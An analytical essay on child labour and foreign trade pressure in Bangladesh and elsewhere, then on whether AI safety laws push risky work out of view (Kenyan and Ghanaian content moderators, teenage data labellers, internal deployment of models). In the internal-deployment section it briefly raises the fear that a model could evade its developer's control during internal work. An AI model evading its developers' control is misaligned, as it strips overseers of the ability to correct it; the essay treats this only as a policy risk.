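The loss to each family also differed, because an Indian child who stayed in work earned perhaps 8 per cent less, while a child dismissed in Dhaka lost her whole wage. If Indian families sent other children to work after a small cut, some families in Dhaka very likely did so after a much larger one. The Indian case may be a closer match for the girls whom factories kept and hid, since an employer taking a risk on a child can pay her less.

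Foreign measures can also put adults out of work, as Nike's departure from Saga Sports did. None of the studies of minimum-age laws includes such job losses, but studies of trade do.

### When exports grow or lose protection

Vietnam relaxed its limits on rice exports in the 1990s, and the price farmers received for rice rose. In *The effect of trade liberalization on child labor*, Edmonds and Pavcnik (2005) used surveys that followed the same households between 1993 and 1998 to compare places with larger and smaller price rises. Child labour fell most where the price rose most, although higher prices could have drawn children into the fields by making their work worth more. The price increases could account for almost half of the decline in child labour in those years, and girls of secondary-school age benefited most.

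Edmonds and Pavcnik concluded that trade sanctions were unlikely to reduce child labour, because they would make families poorer. This conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that losing an export market has the opposite effect of gaining one. Many Vietnamese families grew rice on their own land and so kept the gains from higher prices, whereas a thread-cutter in Dhaka had no similar claim to the price of a shirt. Local rice prices may also have risen alongside other improvements, such as better roads.

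India's tariff cuts of the 1990s more closely resemble the case of an industry in trouble. Edmonds, Pavcnik and Topalova (2010), in *Trade adjustment and human capital investments*, found that child labour fell less, and schooling rose less, in districts whose industries lost the most protection. Poverty also fell less in those districts, leaving them poorer relative to others. Although the children there had not lost jobs through a ban, a boycott that cut orders could make districts relatively poorer in the same way.

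The main evidence for Bangladesh comes from *Manufacturing growth and the lives of Bangladeshi women* (Heath and Mobarak, 2014), which compared villages near garment factories with villages farther away, the years before the factories arrived with the years after, and girls with their brothers. Where garment jobs became available, younger girls were more likely to be in school, older girls were more likely to have paid work, and girls married and had children later. The factories rewarded workers who could read and count, which gave parents a reason to keep their daughters in school. Factory owners may have chosen to build near villages that were already changing, though the comparison with brothers partly accounts for this.

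These findings support one fear about the Harkin Bill, that an actual ban could have greatly harmed girls by shrinking the industry. They don't show that 12-year-olds benefited from being hired. Younger girls benefited from the prospect of a factory job later, which a factory could still offer if it refused to hire anyone under 14. Such an age limit might also have given girls more reason to stay at school.

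*Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg, McLaren and Ruta, 2023) comes closest to testing foreign pressure directly, by comparing what happened to children after trade agreements with and without a ban on child labour. Agreements without a ban reduced child employment and raised school enrolment, particularly among 14- to 17-year-olds, but adding a ban counteracted both effects. This fits the models in which a ban lowers what a child can earn. However, governments choose which agreements to sign, and those that accept a child labour clause may differ from those that don't. A treaty clause is also a weaker and slower threat than the one Dhaka faced in 1992, when a single customer could cancel its orders.

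### Was export work more dangerous?

Whether displacement harms a child depends partly on how dangerous her old job was compared with the next one. In survey data from Bangladesh for 2002 and 2003, children in the export sector were not significantly more likely than other working children to suffer a work-related illness or injury, or to suffer a severe one. These data do not support foreign buyers' general assumption that export factories were more dangerous than other workplaces. By another estimate, about 7.6 per cent of all child workers in the country had a work-related illness or injury.

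The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that the risks were equal, and the survey came too late to describe the factories of 1992. By the time of the survey, inspectors had been visiting BGMEA members for years, and the children still working in their factories may have been the older ones or may have given a false age. Export jobs could have been more dangerous earlier. A survey of ordinary illness and injury can also miss the fire risk from the locked doors and single staircases that American officials saw in 1994, because a building may go years without a fire and then have one that kills dozens of people.

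## Was the pressure a mistake, and what protects children when an industry shuts them out?

UNICEF concluded in 1997 that the good motives behind the Harkin Bill had gone wrong, but Bellamy still wrote that international pressure was undoubtedly important. She objected to the belief that boycotts and sanctions were the only way to make progress, though people often quote the verdict as if it condemned all foreign pressure. Sanctions affect only export industries, and she considered them blunt instruments that may have unforeseen long-term results. She also thought that not everything had been lost in Bangladesh, because the 1995 agreement had followed.

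Bellamy recommended that anyone considering sanctions first assess how they would affect children, and then keep monitoring the effects. In Dhaka, this would have meant finding out how many children the factories employed, what they earned, and which schools could take them. But she wanted the assessment made "at the point of application", and nobody ever applied Harkin's ban. The factories dismissed children because of the threat alone, so a useful assessment would have had to come before the threat. Her recommendation also leaves open who should assess and monitor the effects, and how much harm should be enough to stop a sanction.

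According to the same report, nobody had anticipated what the dismissals would do to the children and their parents. That is hard to accept, because in May 1993, some months before most of the dismissals, a news agency had reported that UNICEF itself opposed abolishing child labour quickly.

### The case against bans

Benjamin Powell, an American economist, goes much further than UNICEF. In *A Case Against Child Labor Prohibitions*, which the Cato Institute published in 2014, he argues that poor families choose the best job available for their children, so taking that job away forces the children into a worse one. He opposes trade sanctions, boycotts and legal bans, and expects child labour to disappear as countries get richer.

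Bangladesh is his main example, but he is careless with the evidence. Like Krugman, he wrongly describes Harkin's bill as a ban on imports from whole countries. He accuses the Department of Labor of sugarcoating when it reported that most of the children were thought to have found other jobs. His evidence for a worse outcome is Krugman's newspaper column and a footnote claiming that UNICEF had reported "many" of the children turning to prostitution, though Bellamy gave no number. Khair's survey would have supported him better, since most of the girls she interviewed preferred the garment factory to any other work.

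Powell has more evidence for his argument about growth. In the World Bank figures he uses, 31 per cent of children aged 10 to 14 were working in the poorest fifth of countries, where average incomes ranged from $600 to $2,000 a year. In the next fifth the share was about 7 per cent, and in the richest it was almost zero. He also cites an estimate by Edmonds and Pavcnik that differences in income per person explain 73 per cent of the variation in child labour between countries. He acknowledges that the correlation doesn't prove that greater wealth reduces child labour, but he thinks this is the most natural explanation.

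Powell adds that today's rich countries restricted child labour late and mildly. England's first enforceable law, in 1833, set the minimum age for textile work at nine. The United States had no lasting national law until 1938, when its average income was more than $10,200 in 2010 prices. According to one study he cites, child labour and compulsory schooling laws together explained at most 5 per cent of the growth in American high-school enrolment between 1910 and 1939. But high-school pupils were older than most of the children dismissed in Dhaka, so this finding is a poor guide to what laws can do for a 10-year-old.

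The main weakness of relying on growth is that it takes so long. A girl who was 11 in 1993 was an adult well before Bangladesh could have become a rich country. Shutting children out of the export factories didn't stop the industry from growing about sevenfold, and replacing them with adults would have added very little to its costs. Growth and an age limit proved compatible, so Powell's evidence for growth is a weak argument against an age limit.

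Powell begins with Halima, an 11-year-old interviewed in 2006 by the National Labor Committee, an American campaign group. She clipped loose threads from underwear in a Bangladeshi factory for eight hours a day, six days a week, and sometimes fell asleep standing up. She earned 53 cents a day, or about $14 a month, hardly more than the $12.50 that AAFLI gave as a child's typical monthly wage in 1994. The foreign pressure and twelve years of growth had done little for her.

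### The campaigners' reply

Michael Nielsen and the campaigners he interviewed for his 2005 article defended the pressure. They argued that employers acted only when their orders were at risk, and that the boycott threat secured the 1995 agreement. They also said that employers, foreign buyers and the Bangladeshi government shared the blame for what happened to the children.

The point about blame is fair. Factory owners had been breaking the law for years, the government had barely enforced it, and the owners chose to dismiss the children without giving them anything to live on. But that doesn't settle whether the threat was wise. Anyone who threatens an employer has to consider how the employer will probably respond, and in Dhaka the cheapest response was to dismiss the children.

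### Would talks without a threat have worked?

Talks alone would probably not have worked, at least not soon. Bangladesh had barred children under 14 from factories since 1965, but according to Bellamy, their illegal employment in the garment industry had attracted little attention in Bangladesh or elsewhere before the Harkin Bill. Even then, BGMEA did not sign the agreement until 1995, two and a half years after AAFLI first proposed schooling and only after AAFLI had renewed the boycott threat.

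The industry was under some kind of threat throughout those years, so this isn't a clean test. Fear may have made the talks harder. An owner who expected to lose customers if he admitted to employing children had good reason to deny it, and UNICEF could hardly arrange schools for children whose employers denied employing them.

In Sialkot, the football makers paid for monitors after their buyers threatened to go elsewhere. The surgical instrument makers in the same district did not, because their buyers never asked them to, and children went on working for them. The comparison is rough, since the two trades differ in other ways, but it supports the campaigners' case.

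Bellamy credits some progress to people in the countries concerned. In India, the Centre for Rural Education and Development Association ran an awareness campaign among community members, loom owners and children, with support from the government and the ILO, and more than 4,500 children left the carpet industry. However, Indian carpet exporters also feared losing the American market in those years, so persuasion may not fully explain the change. In Brazil, trade unions secured child labour clauses in their contracts with employers in 88 municipalities. This was also pressure, but it came from workers who could see its effects. Dhaka's garment workers had no unions strong enough to do the same.

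### Could the threat have come with protection?

The campaigners may have been right that a threat was necessary, but it didn't have to be this one. American buyers demanded factories without children. They could instead have told each factory to list the children it employed, keep paying them until they had a school place, and hire no more children. The buyers would then have kept ordering from factories that did this and stopped ordering from any that dismissed their child workers.

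The cost was manageable. Paying 50,000 children $12.50 a month, AAFLI's figure for a typical wage, would have cost $7.5 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the industry's sales to the United States in 1993. One owner told Alam that the industry sold Americans 150 million shirts a year, which would put the cost at 5 cents a shirt. Schools would have cost extra. Under the 1995 agreement, BGMEA committed about $1 million in all.

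Bangladesh also had an organisation that knew how to teach poor children who worked. According to Bellamy, by mid-1996 BRAC had over 30,000 small schools with close to a million pupils. Lessons lasted two and a half hours a day and fitted around the daily and seasonal work of children aged 8 to 14. Parents paid nothing, and more than 95 per cent of pupils finished the three-year course. At 30 pupils to a school, teaching another 50,000 children would have taken about 1,700 new schools, an increase of less than 6 per cent. BRAC could have provided these places, though not overnight, because it may have been smaller in 1993 and many of its schools were in the countryside.

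Such an offer would have had its own problems. An American chain would have been knowingly buying shirts from factories that broke the law, which would have been hard to defend on *Dateline*. Some families might have sent children to the factories to qualify for the payments, unless only children employed before a certain date could claim them. Owners might also have dragged out the transition, as BGMEA did when it postponed its own 1994 deadline. Outside inspectors could have prevented this, but BGMEA's members particularly objected to them.

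The football agreement in Sialkot shows that help for children could at least come at the same time as a trade threat. Although the programme had faults, a child in Sialkot had a much better chance of a school place than one dismissed from work in Dhaka in 1993.

### Replacing the lost wage

The best test of what a payment can do for children in an export industry is a randomised trial that Edmonds and Shrestha ran in Kathmandu among children associated with carpet factories. Families were selected at random to receive help, so those who got nothing show roughly what would have happened without it. Nobody had such a comparison for Dhaka.

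Some children received a scholarship for school expenses. Others received the scholarship plus a stipend, paid in goods, on condition that they attended school. The scholarship alone increased schooling only at the start of the school year, when most expenses fall due. The scholarship with the stipend raised attendance by 11 per cent, cut the grade failure rate by 46 per cent, and reduced the share of children weaving carpets by 48 per cent.

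The support lasted one year. After it ended, the children who had received it did not differ measurably from the others in schooling or weaving.

The money still did some good, since the children had spent a year doing less weaving and more of them had passed their grade. But the result suggests that a family needs payments for as long as the child would otherwise work. The dismissed children in Bangladesh were just over 13 on average, so a year's payments would have taken many of them to 14, when they could legally return to a factory, but a 10-year-old would have needed four years of payments. The children in Kathmandu were also not necessarily losing a job, and a family that had just lost a wage might have needed a larger stipend to keep a child out of work.

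The size of a scholarship also seemed to matter in an earlier survey. *A little help may be no help at all* (2014) compares children in Nepal's 2010 living standards survey who had scholarships with similar children who did not. Scholarships of a high enough value reduced girls' work by 7.5 hours a week. The scholarships weren't given at random, so other differences between the families could explain part of this, but the result is consistent with the effect of the scholarship alone in the trial.

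Cash for families has much more research behind it. The ILO's *Meta-analysis of the effects of interventions on child labour* (2023) combines the results of 41 studies, about two-thirds of them randomised trials. Cash transfers with conditions, usually that a child attend school, lowered the odds of a child working by 10 per cent, and transfers without conditions lowered them by 11 per cent.

These effects are smaller than they may sound, because a given percentage fall in the odds of working means a smaller percentage fall in the number of children working. If 30 children in 100 work, the odds are 30 to 70. Payments that lowered those odds by 10 per cent would leave about 28 children at work, or two fewer in every 100. The studies also counted any economic activity as work, including an hour's light work on the family farm, so the results don't show whether payments mainly stopped harmful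 work.

CLEAR's *What do we know about the effectiveness of interventions targeting child work* (2022), a review funded by the U.S. Department of Labor, shows how much the results vary. It covers research published between 2006 and 2018 and counts studies instead of averaging their effects.

| Help given | Studies | Less child work | No clear effect | Mixed | More child work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
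| Cash with conditions | 42 | 22 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Cash without conditions | 13 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training and advice | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Scholarships | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reviewers counted a study as showing less child work if it found at least one statistically significant improvement and no significant harm. A study that tested many groups of children and many kinds of work could easily meet this standard. The reviewers had a good degree of confidence in only 30 of the studies. Among the scholarship studies they rated highly, only the trial in Kathmandu found a reduction in child work.

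In some places, children worked more after cash payments. The International Cocoa Initiative's *How do cash transfers affect children's work?* covers 21 studies. In seven, children worked less; in another seven, only some children worked less; and in the remaining seven, children worked more. The reductions were larger for boys and for older children. K4D's *Social Protection and child labour in Asia* describes programmes under which children did less paid work outside the home and more housework. A girl can therefore move from paid work to housework for her own family, and a survey of paid work would record this as an improvement.

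How a family uses the money seems to matter. According to the ILO, small loans, business training and grants of capital raised the odds of a child working by 5 per cent. A mother who buys a sewing machine or opens a stall may need help and turn to her daughter. Bellamy had recommended credit for poor families, and the Bangladesh programme planned to provide it. Credit could still protect a child if it lets the family escape a moneylender, but a loan to start a business may make the child more likely to work.

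Attaching conditions to the payments may matter less. The ILO found almost the same effect with and without conditions. The Kathmandu trial can't settle the question, because every child who received a stipend had to attend school. If conditions make little difference, the Bangladesh programme could have paid children who were too old for its schools or had already finished Grade Five, instead of leaving them with nothing.

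### Schooling and safe work

Raising school attendance is easier than reducing child labour. None of the 59 studies of school attendance and enrolment in CLEAR's review found only harm. But in several places children attended school more and also worked more, including in the Philippines, where a subsidy covered only part of the cost of education, and in a cash transfer trial in Burkina Faso. One possible reason is that some children work to pay for what the subsidy doesn't cover.

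How a programme delivers its help can also change the result. In one study, school meals and food that pupils took home both raised enrolment. The take-home food also reduced productive work for all children, most of all for girls, while the school meals increased the work that boys did. A family can share the food a pupil brings home, and it replaces some of what the child would have earned.

Children nearer the legal working age may need a job more than a school place. If a buyer had insisted on the five-hour limit that Bangladeshi law already set for 14-year-olds, an older girl would have had some income and some time to study. She would have had neither if the buyer wanted no young-looking workers in the factory, as managers in El Salvador believed their customers did. In Brazil, boys whom the higher minimum age had kept out of work were still less likely to have a paid job at 18, so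 shutting teenagers out of work may itself harm them.

There is little evidence, however, on how well safe work protects them. None of the types of help in CLEAR's review was a limited, supervised job for an older child. Bellamy praises Projeto Axé, in the Brazilian city of Salvador, where street children could print T-shirts or make recycled paper while they learned to read, but she gives no figures for what they did afterwards.

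### Finding each child

Someone has to find child workers before payments or school places can help them. Hong Kong required all young workers to carry identity cards with photographs, and its Labour Department made more than 250,000 inspections in 1986. Poor families could also claim public assistance to bring them up to a minimum income. According to Bellamy, Hong Kong had nearly eliminated child labour. But it was also a small, fast-growing city, so the same measures might not work as well in a poor country.

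In Dhaka, a photo card would have made it harder to buy false proof of age, provided the child also had a birth certificate, and a girl dismissed by a factory could have used it to prove she had worked there. But an owner who issues a card to a 12-year-old creates evidence against himself. He is more likely to issue one if declaring her protects him from a fine and from losing his customers, on the condition that he then looks after her.

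Some companies now have rules for what must happen when an inspector finds a child at work. Apple, for example, requires its electronics suppliers to pay for the young worker's safe return home and schooling, continue paying wages during that time, and offer a job once the worker reaches the legal age. If BGMEA's members had followed such a rule in 1993, each dismissed child would have kept an income and had a job to return to at the legal age.

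The weakness is that the supplier pays, so a factory manager can still avoid years of wages and school fees by sending a child away before an inspection, just as owners in Dhaka could avoid their half of the stipend by dismissing children before the survey. Apple has published the number of under-age workers its audits found, but a low number could mean either that suppliers hire few children or that they hide them well. The number also doesn't measure whether those workers finished school or took another job.

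Subcontractors make this harder still. In Dhaka the monitors visited only BGMEA factories, and in Sialkot they could not enter private homes. A buyer who wants to reach children in unmonitored workplaces has to know where every part of the work is done and let a supplier admit to using a workshop without losing the order. Moving all the work into a few large factories makes inspection easier, but it can shut out women who cannot travel to them, as happened when Nike returned to Sialkot.

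### When a buyer wants to leave

European law has moved away from requiring companies to abandon a supplier. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 obliges large companies to look for serious harm, including child labour, in their supply chains and to act on it. Originally, a company that could not stop a severe abuse had to end the relationship as a last resort. The EU removed this duty in amendments adopted in early 2026.

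A company may still have to suspend business with the supplier, but it must first consider whether suspension would cause manifestly more severe harm than the abuse. If it goes ahead, it has to give the supplier reasonable notice and try to limit the damage. This is close to the assessment Bellamy wanted, and it is more useful because it happens before the orders stop.

The rule might have made Nike's departure from Saga slower and less damaging. It would have done less for the children dismissed in Dhaka in 1993, because their employers acted before any buyer had formally suspended an order. The amended directive also applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in turnover, and they do not have to comply until July 2029. A small importer can still drop a supplier if its contract and national law allow it.

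### Who pays

The U.S. Department of Labor was a major funder of this work for many years. It helped fund the monitoring in Dhaka and paid for the ILO's and CLEAR's reviews of what reduces child labour. In March 2025 it cancelled its international grants against child labour, forced labour and human trafficking, worth more than $500 million. Projects in dozens of countries lost their funding before they were due to finish.

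It is hard to say how many children went back to work as a result, because grants of this kind often paid for the follow-up surveys needed to find out. The trial in Kathmandu gives some reason for concern, since its effects on schooling and weaving did not last after the payments stopped. Projects that trained inspectors or changed a country's laws may have more lasting effects.

A public benefit for every poor family would depend less on donors' continued support. It would also reach a child whether she had worked in an export factory, an unregistered workshop or someone else's home, without anyone having to prove where she had been employed. Few countries with much child labour have anything like it. According to *The role of social protection in the elimination of child labour*, Rural 21's summary of a 2022 ILO and UNICEF report, about 1.5 billion children under 15, or 73.6 per cent of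 the world's total, receive no family or child cash benefit.

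## Could AI safety standards move risky work out of view?

Some recent laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply mainly when a product leaves the company that made it, much as the Harkin Bill would have applied when a shirt reached American customs. Such laws could push risky work somewhere harder to see. The best-documented case so far concerns the people who reviewed disturbing posts for Facebook, whose work moved from Kenya to Ghana after some of them sued. In AI model development, the laws leave gaps and companies have reasons to use them, but there is no public evidence yet that a safety rule has moved risky work.

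### Children who label data

AI systems depend on people who label images, transcribe speech and check the systems' output. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, describes millions of these workers, most of them in poorer countries where many young people can't find jobs.

Some of the workers who label data for AI are under age. One interviewed for WIRED's *Underage Workers Are Training AI* came from a poor family and earned $1 to $2 an hour, when his country's minimum wage was about $0.26. Another, in Kenya, joined the labelling company Appen at 16. He told WIRED that many teenagers at his school had signed up with their parents' identity documents. He and his friends worked late into the night after class, often for eight hours or more. Toloka, another labelling platform, said it asks for photo identification if it suspects a user of breaking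 its rules.

The Kenyan boy was 16, old enough for ordinary work under the ILO's convention, though those hours would have left little time for homework or sleep. His parents' documents served the same purpose as the false age certificates in Dhaka. But his story shows only that teenagers were working out of sight, not that a rule had moved them there from another job.

Stricter identity checks might stop some underage workers. Others might borrow an adult's account or find a platform with looser checks, and a teenager earning four to eight times the minimum wage would have a strong reason to try.

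### From Nairobi to Accra

Content moderators look at posts that users or software have flagged and remove those that break a platform's rules. Their decisions also help train AI systems to do the same work. From 2019 to 2023, the contractor Sama employed moderators in Nairobi for Meta, which owns Facebook. Time's *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* reported in 2022 that some took home as little as $1.50 an hour for watching violent and abusive material. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued that year, alleging that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union.

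Publicity helped at first. Perrigo (2022), in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*, reported that Sama raised pay by 30 to 50 per cent two weeks after the investigation appeared, so the lowest-paid moderators would take home about $439 a month, or $2.20 an hour.

In January 2023, Meta decided to close the Nairobi hub, eliminating more than 200 jobs, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws. In March, more than 180 of the moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also said that Majorel, the contractor due to take over the work, had refused to consider them.

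In *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025), Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators' case, gives their side of what followed. It says Meta first planned only to change contractors within Kenya, but left the country after a court ordered the old contracts to stay in force.

The new site remained secret until April 2025, when Wilmot and Hall (2025) revealed in *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence* that about 150 people were moderating Meta's platforms from an anonymous office building in Accra, Ghana. The moderators worked for Majorel, which by then belonged to the French outsourcing company Teleperformance. Meta had refused for months to name the contractor.

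The timing is consistent with the claim that legal action drove the work abroad, but doesn't prove it. Meta decided to close the hub after Motaung's lawsuit but before the group lawsuit. If, as Foxglove says, the plan before the court order was to keep the work in Kenya, then the order mattered more than either lawsuit. Meta has not publicly confirmed this explanation.

### Were conditions worse in Accra?

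Wilmot and Hall reported that conditions in Accra were said to be worse than in Nairobi "in almost every way". Foxglove's co-director, Martha Dark, called the conditions there the worst she had seen in six years of working with moderators. But she was preparing lawsuits at the time, and Teleperformance disputes much of what the moderators say.

Pay is the easiest thing to compare. The *Guardian* saw contracts from Accra and reported, in an article republished by MyJoyOnline, a base wage of about 1,300 cedis (£64) a month. Performance bonuses could bring in up to about 4,900 cedis. Even a moderator who earned that bonus on top of the base wage would make about $410 a month at the exchange rate of the time, slightly less than the lowest-paid moderators in Nairobi took home after their raise.

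Teleperformance says this leaves out allowances that do not depend on performance. With these, it says, local moderators earned about ten times Ghana's minimum wage, and those who had moved from abroad earned 16 times. It also told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that base pay was more than double the minimum (*Social media moderators' lives are getting worse*, 2025). If the base was 1,300 cedis, the minimum was below 650 cedis, so ten times the minimum would be at most about $430 a month, and 16 times at most about $690.

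So even by the company's own figures, a local moderator in Accra probably earned no more than the lowest-paid moderator in Nairobi had three years earlier. Moderators who had moved to Ghana from another country may have earned more. The comparison is rough because the Kenyan figure is after tax, prices differ between the two cities, and Teleperformance also offered housing.

The harm to mental health is harder to compare because the evidence from Kenya comes from medical diagnoses and the evidence from Accra comes from interviews. Doctors diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the Kenyan moderators. Moderators in Accra reported depression, anxiety, insomnia and drug or alcohol abuse, and one said that he had attempted suicide and then lost his job.

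The work became less visible. Moderators in Accra said managers told them to keep their work secret, even from their families. Meta replied that confidentiality protects users' information and moderators' safety, and that moderators may discuss some aspects of the job with relatives.

Here the industry left, whereas in Bangladesh it stayed and the children lost their jobs. Most of the dismissed moderators lost their income, and other people took over the dangerous work.

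The dismissed moderators could at least go to court. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could be sued in Kenya, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. Moving the work had therefore not ended the company's legal risk. The court did not uphold the earlier order to suspend the sackings and keep paying the moderators. Their claim was still before the labour court in Nairobi on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*.

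### The second round of dismissals

Sama kept labelling AI data for Meta after it stopped moderating content. Meta ended that work in April 2026, and the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reported that 1,108 people would lose their jobs.

Many Sama employees suspected that press coverage had contributed to Meta's departure. According to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*, Swedish media had reported on 27 February that Kenyan workers were watching intimate footage recorded by Meta's camera glasses. Some employees blamed colleagues who had talked to journalists. Sama's management never linked the coverage to Meta's departure, and by then Meta had other reasons to leave, including the lawsuits. But the suspicion alone could discourage other workers from speaking out.

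Large technology companies can change contractors fairly easily. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reports findings by the Dutch research group SOMO that Amazon had 18 suppliers of data work and that one client could account for 48 per cent of a supplier's profits. A supplier whose workers complain in public may therefore lose much of its business, with little disruption to the client that leaves. Saga Sports was in a similar position when Nike left.

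### Models that never leave the company

Rules on AI development could displace a different kind of risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines what European and American laws require when a developer uses a model inside the company without selling it, which the paper calls internal deployment. Such a model may write software, analyse private data or help design the next model.

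The version of an AI model that employees use can be more dangerous than the one customers get. Developers normally train a public model to refuse harmful requests. Inside the company, they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let a model change company code or start training runs. The two main fears are that a model could evade its developer's control while doing such work, and that a few people in the company could gain a great deal of power without anyone outside noticing.

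The table summarises three laws and one federal bill, mostly as Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026.

| Law or bill | When outsiders get the model | When only the company uses it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A detailed report on the model | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, a general safety framework, and reports of serious incidents | Whether a model used only internally is covered |
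| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | Confidential risk summaries every three months, and incident reports within 15 days | How much use is "extensive" |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public transparency report | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | How much use is "extensive", and whether the model has a link to New York |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | A ban on release until the developer complies | A duty to hand over materials on request, but no means of enforcing it | How officials would learn that the model exists |

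The EU's AI Act covers an AI system once a company has "put it into service", which includes using it internally. But it refers to general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, only when a company has "placed them on the market". A developer might therefore argue that the law does not cover a model it never sells.

Matteo Pistillo sets out this argument in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) but finds the opposite one more persuasive. To make a model useful, a company normally builds it into a system with tools and permissions. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model inside such a system as having been placed on the market. It excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. The boundary between research and ordinary work is still untested, and it is often hard to say which of the two a model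 is doing when it writes code for its successor.

California's law is clearer that internal use matters. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It counts risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it. But a developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to someone outside the company, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Developers send their summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives no underlying test data and cannot check the summaries independently.

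Legislators had considered a stricter version of the bill. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments removed the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Would a developer keep a model back to avoid the rules?

Kwon and Casper warn that the most capable systems may stay inside companies if oversight concentrates on release. This is a prediction, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to use their best models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI had written about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Heavy internal use today is therefore poor evidence that oversight is keeping systems out of view, just as finding children in Dhaka's workshops in 1994 didn't show that they had come from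 the factories.

A release rule could lengthen internal use even if nobody tried to evade it. Suppose a developer normally uses a new model internally for one month before selling it, and a new rule adds three months of testing. If employees keep using the model during the testing, internal use grows from one month to four.

The delay protects the public from criminals who would misuse the model, because they can't get it yet. It doesn't stop the model from causing harm during the company's own work, and there are now four months in which that could happen. The developer also loses three months of sales, which gives it a reason to finish the tests quickly.

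Several serious incidents in 2026 arose while developers were training or testing models, which showed that the stage before release can be dangerous. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from internal tests, but reportedly kept the base model for further training. This kept the model away from customers without removing the risks of further training. OpenAI acted on its own test results, so the case isn't evidence that a law moved risky work out of view.

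### Smaller developers and contractors

Many of the strictest duties apply only to large companies. In California, developers with revenue below $500 million have to publish only a simpler report, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits only for developers above the same figure. Customers who dislike the safeguards on a large developer's model could switch to a smaller company's model, and researchers who find the rules tiresome could take jobs at smaller companies.

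A large developer might also try to split itself up. California's law makes this harder by counting companies under common control as affiliates. A bigger gap is that a start-up with rich investors could train a powerful model before it had much revenue. Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford an audit than of how dangerous its models are.

Work done by contractors is another possible gap. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious risks, but amendments removed contractors from this protection, according to the Assembly's analysis. If a developer paid an outside firm to test a dangerous model, workers there who saw something go wrong might have less legal protection than the developer's own staff. The moderators' experience suggests why that protection matters. No public report shows a developer outsourcing dangerous tests to avoid these protections.

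### Would a pause send the work abroad?

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that work stopped in one country would continue in another with weaker rules. This could happen in two ways. Developers could move their staff and computers abroad, or foreign competitors could catch up while developers at home wait. The second takes less effort and is probably more likely.

The usual reply is that advanced AI development is much harder to move than sewing. An informal garment workshop needs a room and a few machines. Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Few companies can make these chips, and a data centre is hard to hide. The countries that control the chip supply could therefore make a pause hard to evade if they agreed to work together.

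This reply is strongest for the largest training runs. Once a developer trains a model, anyone with a copy can run it on far fewer chips. A foreign government could also eventually build its own chip industry, and better methods may reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Concentrated chip supply could make displacement slow and expensive for some years, which may be enough for a temporary pause, though not for a permanent ban.

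### When displacement makes things worse

Even if some risky work moves, the total risk may fall. Suppose a rule stops work that carried risk *R*. A share *d* of that work then moves somewhere the rule doesn't apply, where it is *k* times as dangerous. The displaced work carries risk *dkR*, so the rule increases total risk only if *dk* is greater than 1.

If half the work moves and becomes one and a half times as dangerous, *dk* is 0.75 and the total risk falls by a quarter. If all of it moves, with the same increase in danger, the total risk rises by half. Nobody knows how much AI work would move or how much more dangerous it would become.

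A weaker developer might have a low *k* even if it is careless, because its models can do less harm. Suppose a careful leader has a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would do 100 units of damage, so its expected damage is 2 units. A careless follower with a weaker model might have a 4 per cent chance of an accident that would do 25 units, so its expected damage would be 1 unit. Moving the work to the follower would halve the expected damage, at least until the follower's models became as capable as the leader's. Its expected damage would then be 4 units.

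### Where the comparison with child labour fails

The comparison holds best for the workers and is much weaker for the developers. Moderators and data labellers, like the children in Dhaka, are often poor people who lose their income when a foreign company leaves.

A ban can increase child labour when poor families need a certain income to live on. A large AI company that can't sell one model doesn't have to do more dangerous work to survive. It may face pressure from investors and competitors, but it can cut costs, sell an older model or wait.

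The harm also falls on different people. A girl who sewed in a factory bore most of the risks herself, so her preference for the factory over domestic service was a serious argument against closing it to her. A developer that prefers to use a risky model internally is choosing partly for people outside the company, who may never know about it, so its preference is no evidence that the arrangement is good for them.

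Displacement of risky AI work should be easier to study than displacement of child labour. Factories in Dhaka kept children off their registers, and nobody could list the workshops. The developers of the most powerful AI models are few and well known, and New York's law will require the large ones to register with the state. But the registration doesn't reveal which models they are running.

### What records would show that work had moved

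Researchers would first need to know what developers were doing before a rule took effect. The most useful records would show when each company's employees began using a model for real work and when outsiders got access to it. If the gap between those dates grew after a release rule took effect, and grew more for companies covered by the rule than for others, the rule probably contributed. Economists used the same kind of comparison to study India's child labour law.

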